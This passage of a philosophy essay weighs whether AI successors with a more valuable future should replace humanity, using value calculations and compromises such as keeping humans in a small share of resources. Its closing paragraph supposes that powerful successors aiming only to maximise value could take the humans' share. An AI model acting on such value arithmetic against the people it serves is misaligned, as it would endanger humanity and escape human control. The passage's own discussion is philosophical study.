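A gain of 5 is far smaller than the gains that interest people who think about the distant future. MacAskill argues that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall radically short of what is possible. In his illustration, we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and if we avoid it, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing our survival would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 10). Making the future as good as possible if we survive would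 add 72 per cent (0.8 × 90), 36 times as much.

MacAskill isn't arguing for replacement, and says that the argument doesn't require consequentialism. But in one part of *Better Futures*, he and Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could be close to the best possible, if those systems reached the right moral view and acted on it. So someone could worry that keeping the future human would mean settling for a tenth of the value it could have had.

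Suppose a human future is worth 100 and the successors' future is worth 1,000. Quigley's moderate multiplier of 1.2 raises the human future to 120, and even the multiplier of 3 that Quigley found indefensible raises it only to 300. To refuse the exchange, a conservative would have to multiply humanity's value by more than ten. We could follow Bader and speak of respect instead of extra value, but a respect that no gain could outweigh would be an absolute ban, which Cohen didn't defend.

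Uncertainty reduces the expected gain. If the successors' future has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is 100. That is no more than a human future is worth, so even a weak conservative reason would be enough to favor keeping the human future. This argument applies only while the uncertainty lasts.

A better reply is that a vast gain seldom requires total replacement. Suppose that with all the available resources humans would produce a value of 100 and successors 1,000, and that value rises in proportion to resources. If humans kept 1 per cent, they would produce 1 and the successors 990, for a total of 991. Keeping humanity in existence would therefore lose 9, rather than the 900 lost if humans kept everything. A conservative who gave humanity's survival an extra weight of 10 should accept that loss. This weight has to attach to humanity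 as a whole, because a 20 per cent bonus on the welfare of the few remaining humans would add only 0.2.

Shiller's token communities are a version of this compromise. Shiller thinks that if preserving a species has value, a few members are probably enough. But All Souls wouldn't remain the college it is if only two fellows stayed on, in one room, for tourists to look at. Similarly, humanity might survive as a species in a few villages under artificial guardians but lose its cities, its sciences and its power to govern itself. If keeping these took 10 per cent of the resources, humans would produce 10 and successors 900, so the value lost would rise to 90. Cohen's reason would have to be ten times as strong to justify this as to justify keeping only the villages.

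The two groups might also find it hard to live together. Williams imagines benevolent aliens who are unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and who want to live rather closely with us. He suggests that the best we could do might be to live apart and agree not to attack each other. Carlsmith is more hopeful about living with beings unlike ourselves. Love, friendship and conversation all need someone who isn't wholly under our control, so we might lose something if we made every successor in our own image. This is a reason to welcome different beings alongside us, but not to let them replace us.

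Any such arrangement would depend on the successors, who might soon be much stronger than we are. If they cared only about producing as much value as possible, they would notice that they could produce ten times as much with the humans' share of the resources. Humans would be safer if the successors were also value conservatives, at least to some extent. Designing them that way would impose one of our own values on them, though they could use it to protect their own creations as well as ours.
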